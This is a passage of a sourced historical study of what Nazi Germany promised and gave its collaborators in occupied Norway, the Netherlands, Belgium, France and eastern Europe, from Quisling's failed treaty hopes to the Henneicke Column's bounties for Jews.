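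The next day Quisling explained the coming change of government to Admiral Hermann Boehm, the navy's commander in Norway and one of his supporters. By Boehm's account, Terboven had offered a timetable in which Quisling would take office and then begin peace talks, which would finish before 1 May. On that day he would pay a state visit to Germany, and many German officials would leave Norway. Quisling no longer objected to Terboven staying on for the moment. Terboven had persuaded him that Falkenhorst might otherwise declare a state of siege in a crisis and take over his powers.

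Boehm advised Quisling to get written guarantees from both Hitler and Terboven. On 26 January Quisling asked that Terboven's mandate expire within three months of the new government's installation, but he took office without any guarantee that it would.

Boehm detested Terboven and wrote much of this account in 1944 and after the war, so he had reason to make his own advice look wise. But he had already told Raeder on 5 February 1942 that Quisling had gained only an empty title and that a treaty would need weeks or months of preparation. According to other accounts, Terboven insisted from the start that he would stay until there was peace on the eastern front.

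Mispelkamp concludes that Terboven lured Quisling into a hopeless position, but Terboven may have been more sincere. Paul Wegener, his former deputy, wrote to Boehm after the war that Terboven had wanted to leave Norway, had hoped to become Reichskommissar in Belgium, and had been willing to phase out his Norwegian post by October 1942. Even if this is true, only Hitler could grant a treaty.

Quisling put his wishes to Hitler in Berlin on 13 February. Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, wrote in his diary that Quisling expected to build a Norwegian army, defend the harbours himself and eventually have an entirely free Norway. Hitler told Goebbels that he found these ideas naive and had answered evasively. In March, Quisling was still hopeful enough to write another memorandum on relations with Germany.

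### The teachers and the corporate assembly

Quisling's best argument for a treaty would have been that Norway was quiet and obeyed him, but he started a conflict with its teachers in his first week in office. On 5 February he signed two laws. One put children into a youth service modelled on the Hitler Youth, and the other forced teachers into a new association run by his party.

Most teachers refused to join. Bishop Eivind Berggrav and the Norwegian Church supported them, parents protested in large numbers, and the schools closed for a month. Quisling had to ask Terboven's permission to act against the teachers. In March his government had more than 1,000 of them arrested, and about 500 were sent to Kirkenes, in the far north, to do forced labour on German fortifications. They travelled on a steamer designed for 96 passengers, and most of its facilities were for the guards.

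The arrests did not break the teachers' resistance. In May, Quisling reportedly shouted at the staff of a school near Oslo that the teachers had ruined everything for him. The prisoners came home later that year, and the new association never worked as he intended.

The affair improved Terboven's standing with Hitler. In May Hitler called Norway the most difficult commissarship in the Reich and said he was pleased to have a man capable of controlling it. He complained only about the German naval authorities, who had at first refused to ship the teachers because there were not enough lifebelts.

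Quisling also planned a corporate assembly, or Riksting, made up of representatives of occupations rather than members elected by the public. It was to have 120 members from thirteen organisations, six of which existed by the spring of 1942. He hoped it would give his government a legal basis and the authority to sign a peace treaty on Norway's behalf. Norway would then join the Anti-Comintern Pact, raise an army and fight alongside Germany.

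The assembly depended on unions and professional bodies that Quisling's party could control, and their members began to leave. On 20 August a new law banned resignations from leading positions in business organisations. A month later *Fresh Unrest in Norway* (1942), a London report in New Zealand's *Press*, stated that 350,000 trade unionists had resigned and that Berlin had ordered Quisling to postpone the assembly indefinitely. He had meant to open it on 25 September. The number may well be inflated, since it came from Allied territory in wartime, but Quisling did give up the assembly in the form he had planned.

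A treaty with Quisling would have been useful to Germany mainly if other Norwegians accepted it, and by the autumn it was clear that they would not. He had also needed German force to punish the teachers, which weakened his case for sending Terboven home.

### The ban on discussing Norway's status

Hitler replied to Quisling's March memorandum on 22 June. On 11 August he ordered Terboven to control Quisling and keep order in Norway, according to WWII Norge's *August 1942*, part of an online chronology. Hitler also ruled out further talks on Norway's final status until after the war and forbade Quisling to write to him directly.

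Quisling still asked again for a treaty. Hans Lammers, who headed the Reich Chancellery, Hitler's office for government business, replied on 17 September, four and a half months after Terboven's 1 May deadline had passed. He said that Hitler's position had not changed since June and that Hitler would consider a treaty only after the war.

The timetable was the closest Germany came to breaking a promise. But it was apparently only verbal, and Terboven had no authority to bind Hitler to a treaty. Germany therefore disappointed Quisling's hopes rather than breaking a binding commitment, though a senior German official had encouraged those hopes by giving him a date.

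Quisling's German supporters could not help him either. On 23 October Raeder told Boehm that he could do nothing more, except perhaps ask Hitler to let Quisling approach him personally on important political matters. Raeder resigned in January 1943 after a quarrel with Hitler over the surface fleet, and Boehm lost his command soon afterwards.

In October 1942 *Quisling's Desperation*, a newspaper cable citing the Daily Telegraph's Stockholm correspondent, reported that Quisling had smuggled a letter to Berlin asking Hitler to withdraw Terboven and restrain the Gestapo. The story suggests how few options Quisling had left, though it may have been only a rumour. By March 1943 Hitler thought that Terboven had been too drastic and lacked political skill, but he kept him in office until the end of the war.

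In September 1943 Terboven read out a message from Hitler to leading members of Quisling's party. *German Resolve* (1943), a report in New Zealand's Dominion, quotes it from Oslo radio. Hitler declared it his unchangeable will that a "national and Socialist Norway" should arise in liberty and independence after victory, giving up only the functions essential to Europe's security. Accounts disagree on whether Hitler had already told Quisling something similar in April.

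This was an explicit promise, unlike anything Hitler had said about Belgium or Ukraine. But he did not have to do anything until he had won the war, and he could then decide which functions Europe's security required, so an independent Norway might still have had no control over its army, harbours or foreign policy. Germany lost the war, so Hitler never had to keep or break the promise.

### The last meeting with Hitler

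Quisling saw Hitler for the last time in January 1945. He wanted more self-government and an end to German interference in return for supporting Germany in the last phase of the war. He obtained only permission to arm the Hird, his party's paramilitary force, according to WWII Norge's *January 1945*. The chronology dates the meeting to 29 January, but the talks probably began earlier, since *Future of Norway* (1945), in New Zealand's Timaru Herald, prints a London report of them dated the 28th. German sources had announced that Hitler promised to restore Norway's independence, but according to the same report, Norwegian soldiers were already liberating the north alongside the Russians.

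Quisling's government did get the parliament building a few days later. Terboven had used it for most of the occupation and had now moved his administration to a commerce school. On 1 February, exactly three years after the ceremony at Akershus, the Norwegian flag replaced the swastika on the roof. According to the Storting, saboteurs smashed several windows that day.

### Mussert's league of Germanic peoples

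Anton Mussert, a civil engineer, had founded the NSB, the Dutch National Socialist Movement, in 1931. It won almost 8 per cent of the vote in the provincial elections of 1935 but only about 4 per cent in the parliamentary election of 1937, still nearly twice Quisling's best result. During the five days of fighting in May 1940, the Dutch authorities interned thousands of NSB members as a security risk, and Mussert went into hiding.

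Mussert expected the German victory to make him head of a Dutch government. But Seyss-Inquart, who became Reichskommissar at the end of May 1940, preferred to work through the secretaries-general, as the Germans did in Belgium. The secretaries-general could keep the country running, whereas most Dutch people regarded Mussert's party, the NSB, as traitors.

On 27 August 1940 Mussert sent Hitler a plan for a league of Germanic peoples under German leadership. One member would be a Greater Netherlands governed by the NSB and made up of the Netherlands, Belgium and part of northern France. Its French speakers would have to leave. De Clercq, who had been in contact with Mussert since 1935, wanted much the same state.

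Mussert saw the league as a way to remain a German ally and keep a Dutch state. Hitler received him that September but did not adopt the plan. Its main opponents were in the SS, which wanted the Dutch inside a single Greater Germanic Reich. Mussert dropped the idea of a Greater Netherlands under German pressure after mid-1942.

### Rost van Tonningen and the SS

Meinoud Rost van Tonningen, a former League of Nations official in Vienna, had edited the NSB's newspaper and sat for the party in parliament. He welcomed the absorption of the Netherlands into a Germanic Reich, so Himmler preferred him to Mussert. His ally Henk Feldmeijer led the Dutch SS, which had begun in September 1940 as a branch of the NSB but in practice followed Himmler.

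Rost van Tonningen soon had more administrative power than his party leader. Seyss-Inquart put him in charge of the socialist and communist parties in July 1940, and in 1941 made him president of the Dutch central bank and head of the finance ministry. His predecessor at the bank, L. J. A. Trip, had resigned rather than accept the abolition of currency controls between the Netherlands and Germany. Under Rost van Tonningen, Germans could buy Dutch goods freely with marks, which the central bank then had to accept.

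Mussert kept his position because he had a German protector of his own, Fritz Schmidt, who represented the Nazi Party in Seyss-Inquart's administration and did not want the SS to control Dutch fascism. Seyss-Inquart had a low opinion of Mussert, whom he called a liberal nationalist attempting fascist methods, but could use him to limit the influence of the SS. The threat of being replaced by Rost van Tonningen also gave Mussert a strong reason to obey.

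Mussert visited Hitler again on 12 December 1941 and swore a personal oath of loyalty to him. Two days later Seyss-Inquart made the NSB the only legal party. The NSNAP, a smaller Nazi party that wanted the Netherlands to join Germany, had to merge with it. According to a German wartime report printed in *Nederlandse historische bronnen 1* (1979), the NSB resisted admitting the NSNAP's uncompromisingly pro-German members, and relatively few got in. The monopoly did not give Mussert a place in government, but it helped him keep some opponents out of his party.

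### "Leader of the Dutch People"

Mussert still wanted to head a national government, and he raised this with Hitler in December 1942. Seyss-Inquart announced the outcome at an NSB rally on 13 December, when Mussert received his title. According to *Future of Holland Fixed*, a London press report, Hitler had decided that the Dutch would not be treated as a conquered people, that they must come closer to Nazism, and that the Dutch Nazis under Mussert would bring this about. The country's future would have to wait for the settlement of Europe.

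Quisling had received much the same answer about Norway three months earlier. The trouble his government had caused probably made Hitler less willing to try a similar government in The Hague.

The title meant that German officials were supposed to consult Mussert on important appointments and measures, and early in 1943 he named delegates to advise on the work of the ministries. But he could not issue laws, dismiss a secretary-general or give orders to the police. His delegates had little power, but the resistance treated them as members of a government. In February it shot one of them, General Hendrik Seyffardt, within days of his appointment. Mussert lost his most useful German ally when Schmidt died in June. In a July letter to his wife, Himmler described Mussert as a small, narrow-minded man.

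### What the two leaders could decide

| | Quisling, from February 1942 | Mussert, from December 1942 |
|---|---|---|
| **Appointments** | Chose and dismissed ministers, under Terboven's supervision | Could recommend people; Seyss-Inquart had the final say |
| **Legislation** | Issued 536 laws between 1942 and 1944, though Terboven could overrule him | None; Seyss-Inquart and the secretaries-general issued decrees |
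| **Police** | Had a police ministry, under a minister who also led the Norwegian SS; no control over the German police | None; Himmler's representative, Hanns Rauter, controlled the German police and directed the Dutch police |
| **Foreign relations** | No foreign ministry and no peace treaty | No foreign ministry and no say over the country's future |

Both titles were nominal, but Quisling's carried considerably more power than Mussert's. His laws changed people's lives, and he had ministries to enforce them. But he could do little when Terboven acted alone. In October 1942 Terboven declared a state of emergency in Trondheim and had ten hostages shot. In November 1943 German police arrested more than 1,200 students in Oslo. Terboven had not consulted Hitler, who was angry when he learned of the arrests.

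### Local office and persecution

The two parties gained more in the town halls than their leaders did in government. In 1941 Seyss-Inquart transferred the powers of the elected Dutch councils to the mayors. NSB men then became mayors of Rotterdam, The Hague and Utrecht, among many other places. In Norway, mayors who joined Quisling's party also gained wider powers. These posts came with salaries, but their political value was control over local officials and records.

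In return, Germany wanted men for the eastern front, and Mussert had to supply them, according to *15 December*, a wartime diary entry by a hostile Dutch observer. The diarist also wrote that anyone in a black shirt could now become a mayor, a police chief, an executioner's assistant or a recruiter.

Quisling used his power against Norway's Jews. He restored a constitutional clause barring Jews from entering the country, which Norway had removed in 1851. In October and November 1942 he signed laws to register all Jews, arrest Jewish men and seize Jewish property. Germany organised the deportations, but Norwegian police made arrests throughout the country. According to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum, 772 of Norway's roughly 2,100 Jews were deported, and only 34 of them survived. About 1,000 others escaped to Sweden, some because Norwegian policemen had warned them.

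Quisling's government also used its laws against disobedient officials. Gunnar Eilifsen, a police officer, refused to arrest young women who had not reported for labour service. In August 1943 the government had him executed under a law it applied retroactively.

The harm NSB members did in the Netherlands did not depend on Mussert's title. In February 1941 the party's uniformed men attacked Jews in Amsterdam, and one of them, Hendrik Koot, died after a fight. The Germans used the violence as a pretext to seize about 400 young Jewish men. From 1942 NSB members in the police helped round up Jews for deportation. In September 1943, in reprisal for attacks on collaborators, members of the Dutch SS began secretly murdering people suspected of anti-German views, and they killed more than 50 over the following year.

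## 1943 to 1945: annexation in Flanders and late promises in the east

Hendrik Elias, who became leader of the VNV on 23 October 1942, never received even a title like Mussert's. Within a few months, the British had driven Rommel out of Egypt and Germany had lost an army at Stalingrad. As the war turned against it, Germany eventually offered its collaborators in eastern Europe more, but it offered the VNV less each year and finally annexed Flanders on paper.

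### Elias and the threat of a civil government

Elias wanted Germany to recognise the Flemings as a people with their own administration inside a league of Germanic states. In his first major speech as leader, on 20 December 1942, he also attacked the secretaries-general who ran the Belgian ministries, hoping to force a decision in the VNV's favour. He soon dropped these public attacks. According to De Wever's encyclopedia entry *Elias, Hendrik J*, colleagues had persuaded him that the fall of the secretaries-general would also bring down the military administration and replace it with a civil government friendly to the SS. Such a government would probably favour DeVlag, the VNV's SS-backed rival, so Elias defended the military administration even though it had promised him nothing.

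On 7 May 1943 Elias sent an ultimatum to Eggert Reeder, the military administration's chief official. He wanted an official German statement on the future of the Flemish people, or a gesture such as a reception by Hitler, and he threatened to withdraw the VNV from collaboration if German policy remained ambiguous. He wrote that everywhere he went people asked him what guarantee he could offer in return for the labour and blood he was demanding, and how he knew that Germany would not throw him away like a squeezed lemon. He admitted he had nothing to show them except his trust in Hitler.

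Hitler did not receive Elias. Earlier that month Himmler had received Jef Van de Wiele, DeVlag's leader, and a German diplomat in Brussels took seriously a rumour that Germany would divide Belgium into two Reichsgaue by the autumn, under Van de Wiele and Léon Degrelle. Elias met Gottlob Berger, the SS recruiting chief, in June. By Elias's account, Berger gave him dinner and a pistol and told him he was not cooperating, but did not explain what he should have done.

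When Elias broke with the SS that August, Reeder defended him. He reported that about 1,300 VNV members held leading posts in Belgian local and central government, and that he had no other pro-German people to replace them. Himmler called Elias's conduct blackmail and told Reeder to find out which members of DeVlag and Rex could take over in each town and village. In his reply of 18 October, which De Wever quotes, Reeder wrote that he had only ever supported the VNV because it was useful, and that this support must end once the party did German interests more harm than good.

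The VNV's soldiers were in a worse position because they could not leave. The men of the Flemish Legion had sworn to obey Hitler in the fight against Bolshevism. On 9 November 1943, after Himmler had moved them into a Waffen-SS brigade, they had to take a new oath to fight on any front. One volunteer wrote home that 400 to 500 of the 2,360 Flemings on parade kept their arms down and stayed silent, but that fewer than 200 still refused when they had to sign individually. Elias advised the men to swear because he feared that refusing would destroy them.

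### Himmler's answer

In December 1943 Elias gave up most of what he had been holding out for. He wrote to Himmler that he would abandon the aim of a Greater Netherlands if Germany recognised the Flemings as a people. He had already told the senior SS representative in Belgium that he would submit to Himmler even if Himmler wanted him to resign.

The letter got Elias an interview at Salzburg at the end of February 1944, but Himmler made him share it with his rival, Van de Wiele. Elias asked Himmler to dissolve DeVlag and the Flemish branch of the Hitler Youth, and to have Germany solemnly declare that it would recognise the Flemings in the Europe of the future. Himmler would recognise only the existence of the Dutch language. He said Germany could not be expected to give up the mouths of the great German rivers. Elias then offered to dissolve the VNV, but Himmler told him to carry on the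 struggle.

This was a clear refusal from the man Hitler had put in charge of policy towards the "Germanic" peoples. Elias could no longer claim that subordinates were hiding the Flemish case from Hitler, yet he kept the VNV collaborating. After the war he said he had expected a compromise peace in which German troops would leave Belgium, the Allies would not occupy it, and the VNV would help keep order alongside Belgians loyal to the king. De Wever finds that this plan rested on speculation and cannot establish whether Elias held it at the time or constructed it afterwards.

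The VNV had little chance of changing sides. Jan Brans, an editor of its newspaper, went to Spain in December 1943 and, without a mandate from the party, asked an agent of the Belgian government in London for terms. By Brans's account, the VNV would have to dissolve itself, withdraw the Flemish Legion, explain its reasons publicly and accept the Belgian state. In return, the government would punish VNV members leniently. The party could not have withdrawn the Legion, because the SS controlled it.

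### Civil administration in July, Reichsgaue in December

On 12 or 13 July 1944, five weeks after the Allied landings in Normandy, Hitler replaced the military administration with the civil government that Elias had feared. Its head was Reichskommissar Josef Grohé, the Nazi Party's regional leader in Cologne. According to Europe Remembers' *Josef Grohé*, Hitler made the change because he thought the army was too lax in fighting the resistance. Grohé's administration gave no role to the VNV or its leader. It governed for less than two months before British troops entered Brussels on 3 September.

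CegeSoma's *Archives VNV (Vlaamsch Nationaal Verbond)*, a guide to the party's records, also dates Hitler's order to annex Flanders to July. Belgium's governor changed that month, but the country remained occupied territory. Germany proclaimed a Reichsgau Flandern and a Reichsgau Wallonien only in December 1944, when the Allies held Belgium. Hitler may have decided on annexation in July, and Himmler had already spoken of the two Reichsgaue by then.

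Van de Wiele and Degrelle received offices that existed mostly on paper. According to Vanhoof's *The history of the DeVlag* (2012), Van de Wiele became Gauleiter, or governor, of Reichsgau Flandern. De Wever instead writes that Hitler had made him "Landsleider", leader of the Flemings, that autumn, and that Ribbentrop received him on 15 December as head of a Flemish liberation committee. De Wever is the more reliable source, and a liberation committee also suited the moment better, because Germany was about to attack through the Ardennes and wanted Belgians who would return with its troops. Under either title, Van de Wiele governed only Flemish refugees in Germany. For years he had asked for annexation without conditions, and Germany granted it when it no longer held any of Flanders.

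Elias refused to work with Van de Wiele. At the end of December, SS security service officials in Berlin told Elias to cooperate or never see Flanders again, and in January they interned him in an Alpine hotel.

### What Degrelle's movement received

Degrelle, the leader of Rex, had more success with the SS than Elias, even though Degrelle's followers spoke French. He had fought on the eastern front since 1941, and in January 1943 he declared that the Walloons were a Germanic people. Himmler accepted this, and in June the SS took over the Walloon Legion from the German army. Degrelle had given up the idea of a Belgian state under his leadership in exchange for a patron more powerful than Reeder.

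Degrelle gained high German decorations, command of a Waffen-SS unit and a great deal of publicity, but his movement gained much less. Rexists had already become mayors of several industrial cities under the military administration, and the resistance was killing them. Ribbentrop received Degrelle as leader of the Walloons on 8 December 1944, a week before Van de Wiele. When the Ardennes offensive retook a strip of eastern Belgium, Degrelle followed the troops in, but the Germans had to retreat within weeks and he never governed it.

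### Rejected plans for the Baltic countries

In late 1942 Alfreds Valdmanis, a member of Latvia's self-administration, proposed that Latvia raise an army of 100,000 men if Germany gave it the same status as Slovakia. Rosenberg's ministry, which in 1941 had planned to absorb the Baltic countries, now drafted plans for their autonomy. Hitler rejected autonomy in early 1943 and again that autumn.

Hitler did approve SS legions of Latvians and Estonians, so Germany gained soldiers without granting the political status proposed in return. In February 1943 Rosenberg issued a decree restoring private property in the three Baltic countries, but his officials returned farms and businesses slowly. A year later, with the Red Army at Estonia's border, Jüri Uluots publicly supported a German call-up that he had earlier opposed. He received no political concession, but he wanted to keep the Soviet army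 out, and only Germany could arm his countrymen.

The Lithuanians negotiated harder. Most had ignored a German attempt to raise an SS legion in 1943, and the Germans had responded by closing the universities and sending prominent Lithuanians to a concentration camp. In February 1944 German officials accepted the terms of General Povilas Plechavičius for a defence force that would have Lithuanian officers and serve only inside Lithuania. About 20,000 men volunteered, twice as many as the Germans had planned for. That spring German commanders demanded men to serve elsewhere and tried to put the force under the SS. Plechavičius told his men to go home. In May the Germans arrested him, shot dozens of his soldiers and, in breach of the terms, sent thousands of others to serve with German units.

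### The Belarusian Central Council

On 21 December 1943 Curt von Gottberg, an SS general who governed from Minsk, set up the Belarusian Central Council. Partisans had killed his predecessor, Wilhelm Kube, in September and controlled much of the countryside. The council's president, Radaslau Astrouski, had worked for the Germans in several occupied towns. The council received responsibility for schools, culture and welfare, but could only advise on other matters.

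Von Gottberg mainly wanted men to fight the partisans. In March 1944 the council ordered a call-up for a Belarusian Home Defence force, and more than 20,000 men reported. The Germans then allowed the council to hold a national congress in Minsk on 27 June. About a thousand delegates declared the council the only lawful representative of Belarus. The Soviet summer offensive had begun days earlier, and the Red Army took Minsk on 3 July.

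### The release of the Ukrainian leaders

Germany's first late concession to Ukrainians was military. In April 1943 the SS began recruiting a division in Galicia, and tens of thousands of men applied. The SS allowed the division Greek Catholic chaplains, though it had denied chaplains to the Flemish Legion. But it named the division after Galicia, and Himmler forbade his officers to call it Ukrainian.

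In September 1944 the Germans freed Stepan Bandera and Yaroslav Stetsko, whom they had held since the summer of 1941. In October they freed Andriy Melnyk, whom they had arrested earlier that year. The Germans hoped the three men would rally Ukrainians against the Red Army, which had taken Lviv in July. Germany still did not recognise the state that Stetsko had proclaimed.

### Vlasov's committee

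The Germans captured the Soviet general Andrei Vlasov in July 1942. He offered to lead Russians against Stalin, and German army officers put his name on leaflets aimed at Soviet soldiers. In June 1943 Hitler told Field Marshal Keitel that Germany would never build a Russian army and would use Vlasov only for propaganda.

Himmler, who had ridiculed Vlasov in speeches, met him on 16 September 1944 and agreed to a political committee and an army. On 14 November, in Prague, Vlasov proclaimed the Committee for the Liberation of the Peoples of Russia. Its manifesto called for the overthrow of Stalin, an honourable peace with Germany, the end of collective farms, and equality and self-determination for all the peoples of Russia.

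These promises came from Vlasov, not Hitler. Germany gave the committee recognition, credit and soldiers, and formed two divisions, far fewer than Vlasov had hoped for. Hitler made him their commander in January 1945. The first division fought briefly on the eastern front in April, then fought German troops in May to help the Czech uprising in Prague.

Many Ukrainian leaders refused to join a committee under a Russian general, so in March 1945 Rosenberg's ministry recognised a separate Ukrainian National Committee under General Pavlo Shandruk as the representative of Ukrainians in Germany. Shandruk also took formal command of the Galician division, whose men swore a new oath to Ukraine in late April, about two weeks before the war ended.

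### How far the promises grew

| Date | What Germany conceded | What it still held |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1943 | Private property in the Baltic countries, in principle; no autonomy | All three countries |
| December 1943 | Belarusian Central Council | Minsk and most of Belarus, apart from the south-east and large partisan areas |
| February 1944 | A Lithuanian force under its own officers, until May | All of Lithuania |
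| September–October 1944 | Freedom for Bandera, Stetsko and Melnyk | Almost none of Ukraine |
| November 1944 | Recognition of Vlasov's committee | No Russian territory |
| December 1944 | Paper offices for Van de Wiele and Degrelle | None of Flanders; part of the Ardennes for a few weeks |
| February 1945 | A Latvian National Committee | Courland, in western Latvia |
| March 1945 | Recognition of Shandruk's committee | No Ukrainian territory |

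Writers on the occupation often suggest that Germany promised more as it became less able to deliver, and this is true of Ukraine and Russia. Hitler refused to recognise any Ukrainian authority in 1941, and his government recognised one only in 1945, when it could no longer give that authority a country.

Hitler's decision on the Baltic countries suggests that losing battles was not enough to change his policy. He rejected autonomy for them just after Stalingrad, when he still held all three and any concession would have limited what he could do there. When he recognised a committee for land he had already lost, he gave up almost nothing.

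Some of the largest grants also came early. Germany gave the Slovaks a state in 1939 and the Croats one in 1941, when it was gaining territory. In the autumn of 1942, near the farthest point of its advance, the German army let the Karachai, a Muslim people of the northern Caucasus, run many of their own local affairs.

Flanders is also an exception, because Himmler regarded the Flemings as Germans who had strayed from the Reich. He refused Elias a declaration in February 1944 but allowed Vlasov a committee seven months later. Himmler could find Flemings willing to fight for annexation, but few Russians would have fought to become German subjects.

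The Cossacks, some of whom had joined the Germans in southern Russia, are a stranger exception. In November 1943, after the Red Army had retaken their homelands, Keitel and Rosenberg promised to restore their land and, if the war made this impossible, to settle them elsewhere temporarily. In 1944 Germany settled thousands of them in other people's villages in north-eastern Italy.

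## Money, posts and property: what individual collaborators received

Germany settled the Cossacks in Italian villages by giving them other people's houses. It also used other people's money and property to reward many individual collaborators, who received salaries from local public funds, goods taken from Jews and money that the occupied countries had to supply. These rewards were far smaller than a state or a peace treaty, but Germany delivered them more often.

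### Posts and privileges

Norway, the Netherlands and Belgium paid most of the salaries of party members in their town halls, police forces and ministries, so Germany could reward a supporter by making him mayor without spending its own money.

A good post could also draw a man away from his party. Outsiders saw the appointments of VNV members to Belgian government service as a sign that the party was coming to power, but De Wever wonders whether De Clercq regretted seeing his best people leave.

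The Dutch National Socialist party, the NSB, grew from about 27,000 members in June 1940 to more than 75,000 in the third quarter of 1941, according to *Dutch National Socialist Party (NSB) (in numbers)* by NIOD, the Dutch institute for war documentation. Historians long assumed that most of the newcomers joined to get jobs. Damsma and Schumacher tested this assumption in *‘De strijd om Amsterdam’*, using party newspapers, diaries and the case files of 45 Amsterdam members.

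The city administration created "assistant" posts especially for members of the NSB, the Dutch Nazi party. Members could keep their bicycles and radios when other people had to hand theirs in, and some could go out after curfew if they wore uniform. Many got extra food coupons, especially if they had a son at the front.

But members also gave up time and safety. The NSB held 543 closed meetings in the Amsterdam district in 1944 and expected members to sell its newspaper in the street. Opponents broke members' windows every week. One shoemaker joined because he thought a cautious link with the pro-German side might be useful. He refused to march and skipped any meeting that was not about shoemaking. His group leader kept pressing him, and he resigned within months.

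Damsma and Schumacher conclude that most members probably joined from a mixture of idealism, self-interest and social ties. Later membership figures partly support this. NSB membership rose from just over 63,000 at the end of 1943 to around 74,000 in July 1944, when Germany was clearly losing and a job from the party had poor prospects.

NSB membership did not guarantee a post either. According to Van Setten, a researcher on wartime regulations quoted in NL Times (2023), the Germans valued experienced Dutch civil servants and worked with them to keep out pushy and incompetent NSB members.

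Mussert had little power as "Leader of the Dutch People", but he became rich. The historian Tessel Pollmann found that he stole about a million guilders, worth about five million euros today. Most of the money was meant for rebuilding Rotterdam after the German bombing but went to his printing business in Utrecht.

### Soldiers' families and party subsidies

About 25,000 Dutchmen volunteered for the Waffen-SS, the largest group from any occupied country, according to NIOD figures in DutchNews (2019). They were paid as soldiers, and their families received support while they were away. The NSB in Amsterdam also collected money and goods for the men, held parties for their children and organised evenings to support their relatives.

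Some wounded volunteers received money for the rest of their lives. In 2019 Germany was still paying benefits to Dutch SS veterans. The German authorities said they did not pay war criminals but would not name the recipients, so outsiders could not check this. The post-war German state made these payments, so they are not evidence that the Nazi government kept its promises.

Germany also subsidised parties and newspapers, often before it invaded, as it did with the Breton nationalists and Quisling's movement. The subsidies gave it contacts and information cheaply, without committing it to anything further.

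### The Henneicke Column

In March 1943 German police officials in the Netherlands estimated that about 25,000 Jews had fled or gone into hiding. To find them, the Germans offered 7.50 guilders for each Jew handed over, regardless of age, according to Joods Monument's *Kolonne Henneicke*. The reward was available to private individuals, Amsterdam policemen and the Dutch staff of the Zentralstelle, the German office that organised the deportations.

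About fifty of these staff worked under Willem Henneicke, a former car mechanic with contacts in the underworld. TracesOfWar's *Column Henneicke* describes how his unit began by searching for valuables that Jews had left with friends and neighbours. The Germans had dismissed Henneicke's predecessor because too much property vanished before the removal men arrived. Under Henneicke, the men concentrated on hunting people. Nearly all of them came through the regional employment office, and the only requirement was NSB membership.

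The Los Angeles Times article *Nazis Paid Bounty Hunters to Turn In Jews, Book Says* describes a book by the journalist Ad van Liempt, who counts 54 bounty hunters. He writes that they earned about 15 guilders a week, plus a bounty for each captured Jew equal to half a week's basic pay. *Betrayer's Bounty*, on tweedewereldoorlog.nl, shows one of the few surviving receipts, for five bounties totalling 37.50 guilders.

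The column caught about 8,500 people in roughly six months. If the Germans paid the standard bounty for all of them and the men shared it equally, they earned:

- in total, 8,500 × 7.50 = 63,750 guilders;
- for each man, 63,750 ÷ 54 = about 1,180 guilders, or 45 guilders a week for 26 weeks;
- with basic pay, 45 + 15 = about 60 guilders a week.

An unskilled worker in a Dutch city usually earned a little over 20 guilders a week at the time, so the average hunter would have made more than twice as much. The Times of Israel's figure of five guilders for an unskilled labourer's weekly pay is almost certainly too low.

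The men's real incomes varied widely around this average. Only about half of them worked full time. The Germans could double the bounty if the captured person had broken a regulation, which would raise the total, but Joods Monument's *Kopgeld* counts 8,500 arrests under the whole scheme, including those by private individuals, so the column's share may have been smaller. The hunters also stole from the people they arrested. TracesOfWar reports that men who had been living on unemployment benefit were soon fairly prosperous.

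Informants received a modest fee from a separate budget. The Times of Israel, citing research by Pinchas Bar Efrat, reports that the bounty rose from an initial five guilders to 40 towards the end of the war, perhaps because the remaining Jews were harder to find.

According to van Liempt, the hunters knew that their victims would probably be killed. They travelled for days to capture a three-year-old girl, Floortje Citroen, whom the Germans later gassed at Sobibor.

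### Homes, shops and firms taken from Jews

The Germans kept most of the property they took from Dutch Jews. Regulations of 1941 and 1942 forced Jews to declare their possessions and surrender them to Lippmann, Rosenthal & Co., an Amsterdam bank the Germans used for this purpose. After the Germans deported a family, clerks listed everything in the home. The removal firm of Abraham Puls, an NSB member, then emptied the home. Much of the furniture went to Germany to refurnish bombed homes and offices.

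Dutch collaborators gained mainly from wages, contracts and theft. Damsma and Schumacher found that some Amsterdam NSB members used Jewish property to add to their incomes and furnish their homes.

Local people could gain more where a collaborating government controlled the seizures, as in Slovakia, where the state's clients took over Jewish businesses. In France, according to the Mission d’étude sur la spoliation des Juifs de France, an official commission, Vichy and the Germans barred Jews from many professions and confiscated every kind of property they owned. French people could buy Jewish shops and firms, while German agencies emptied Jewish apartments and took works of art.

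Many people who had never helped Germany also gained from the persecution of Jews. A shopkeeper or doctor profited when the authorities shut down a Jewish competitor, whatever he thought of the occupation. This makes it difficult to separate the rewards of collaboration from what people gained through persecution more widely.

### Buying for the Germans in Paris

The largest private fortunes came from trade. Germany made the Banque de France credit it with far more francs than its troops needed and spent the surplus on French goods. INHA, France's national institute for art history, quotes André Istel, who in 1944 called this a scientific method of looting. According to Historia, France in effect paid twice to supply its own produce.

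German agencies spent part of the money through secret purchasing offices. Hermann Brandl, an Abwehr officer known as "Otto", ran the most notorious of them in Paris. His staff bought large quantities of medicines, machinery, vehicles and office equipment. They paid cash and did not ask the seller's name or where the goods came from. By the spring of 1941 the business employed about 400 people. The German agencies also used French criminals to pressure reluctant sellers.

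A German report of January 1943 put black-market purchases in France at 929.1 million Reichsmarks, according to *Traitors, Trafiquants, and the Confiscation of ‘Illicit Profits’ in France, 1944–1950* (Mouré and Grenard, 2008). At the official rate this was 18.6 billion francs, about what France paid Germany in 46 days under the original occupation charge of 400 million francs a day. The Nuremberg record at Harvard Law School gives a total of about 1,108 million Reichsmarks, apparently for several occupied countries. If both figures come from the same accounts, France supplied 84 per cent of the total.

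These sums made some middlemen extremely rich. Joseph Joanovici, a Jewish scrap-metal dealer from what is now Moldova, became a millionaire by selling metal to the Abwehr's buyers. Mandel Szkolnikoff, also Jewish, supplied textiles to the German navy and then to the SS, invested his profits in buildings and became a billionaire in francs.

For both men, German protection was probably worth more than the money, but it was not secure. The Germans arrested Joanovici in 1941 for selling them defective materials and held him for several months before he bribed his way out. From 1942, Henri Lafont, a gangster working for the German police, protected him from deportation. Joanovici also used some of his profits to finance the Resistance.

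### Did party members do better than other people?

Joanovici and Szkolnikoff were exceptional, so their careers are a poor guide to what ordinary collaborators gained. Counting party members' promotions is not enough to measure what they gained from membership either, because ambitious people may be more likely both to join a ruling party and to do well without it.

Blum and de Bromhead (2017), in *Rise and Fall in the Third Reich*, tried to separate the two effects for Germany itself. They used the military files of 13,962 ordinary soldiers and non-commissioned officers, most of them conscripts, from units raised in north-western Germany. The files recorded each man's job, the job he had trained for and his father's job, which they ranked from 1 for unskilled workers to 5 for professionals such as doctors.

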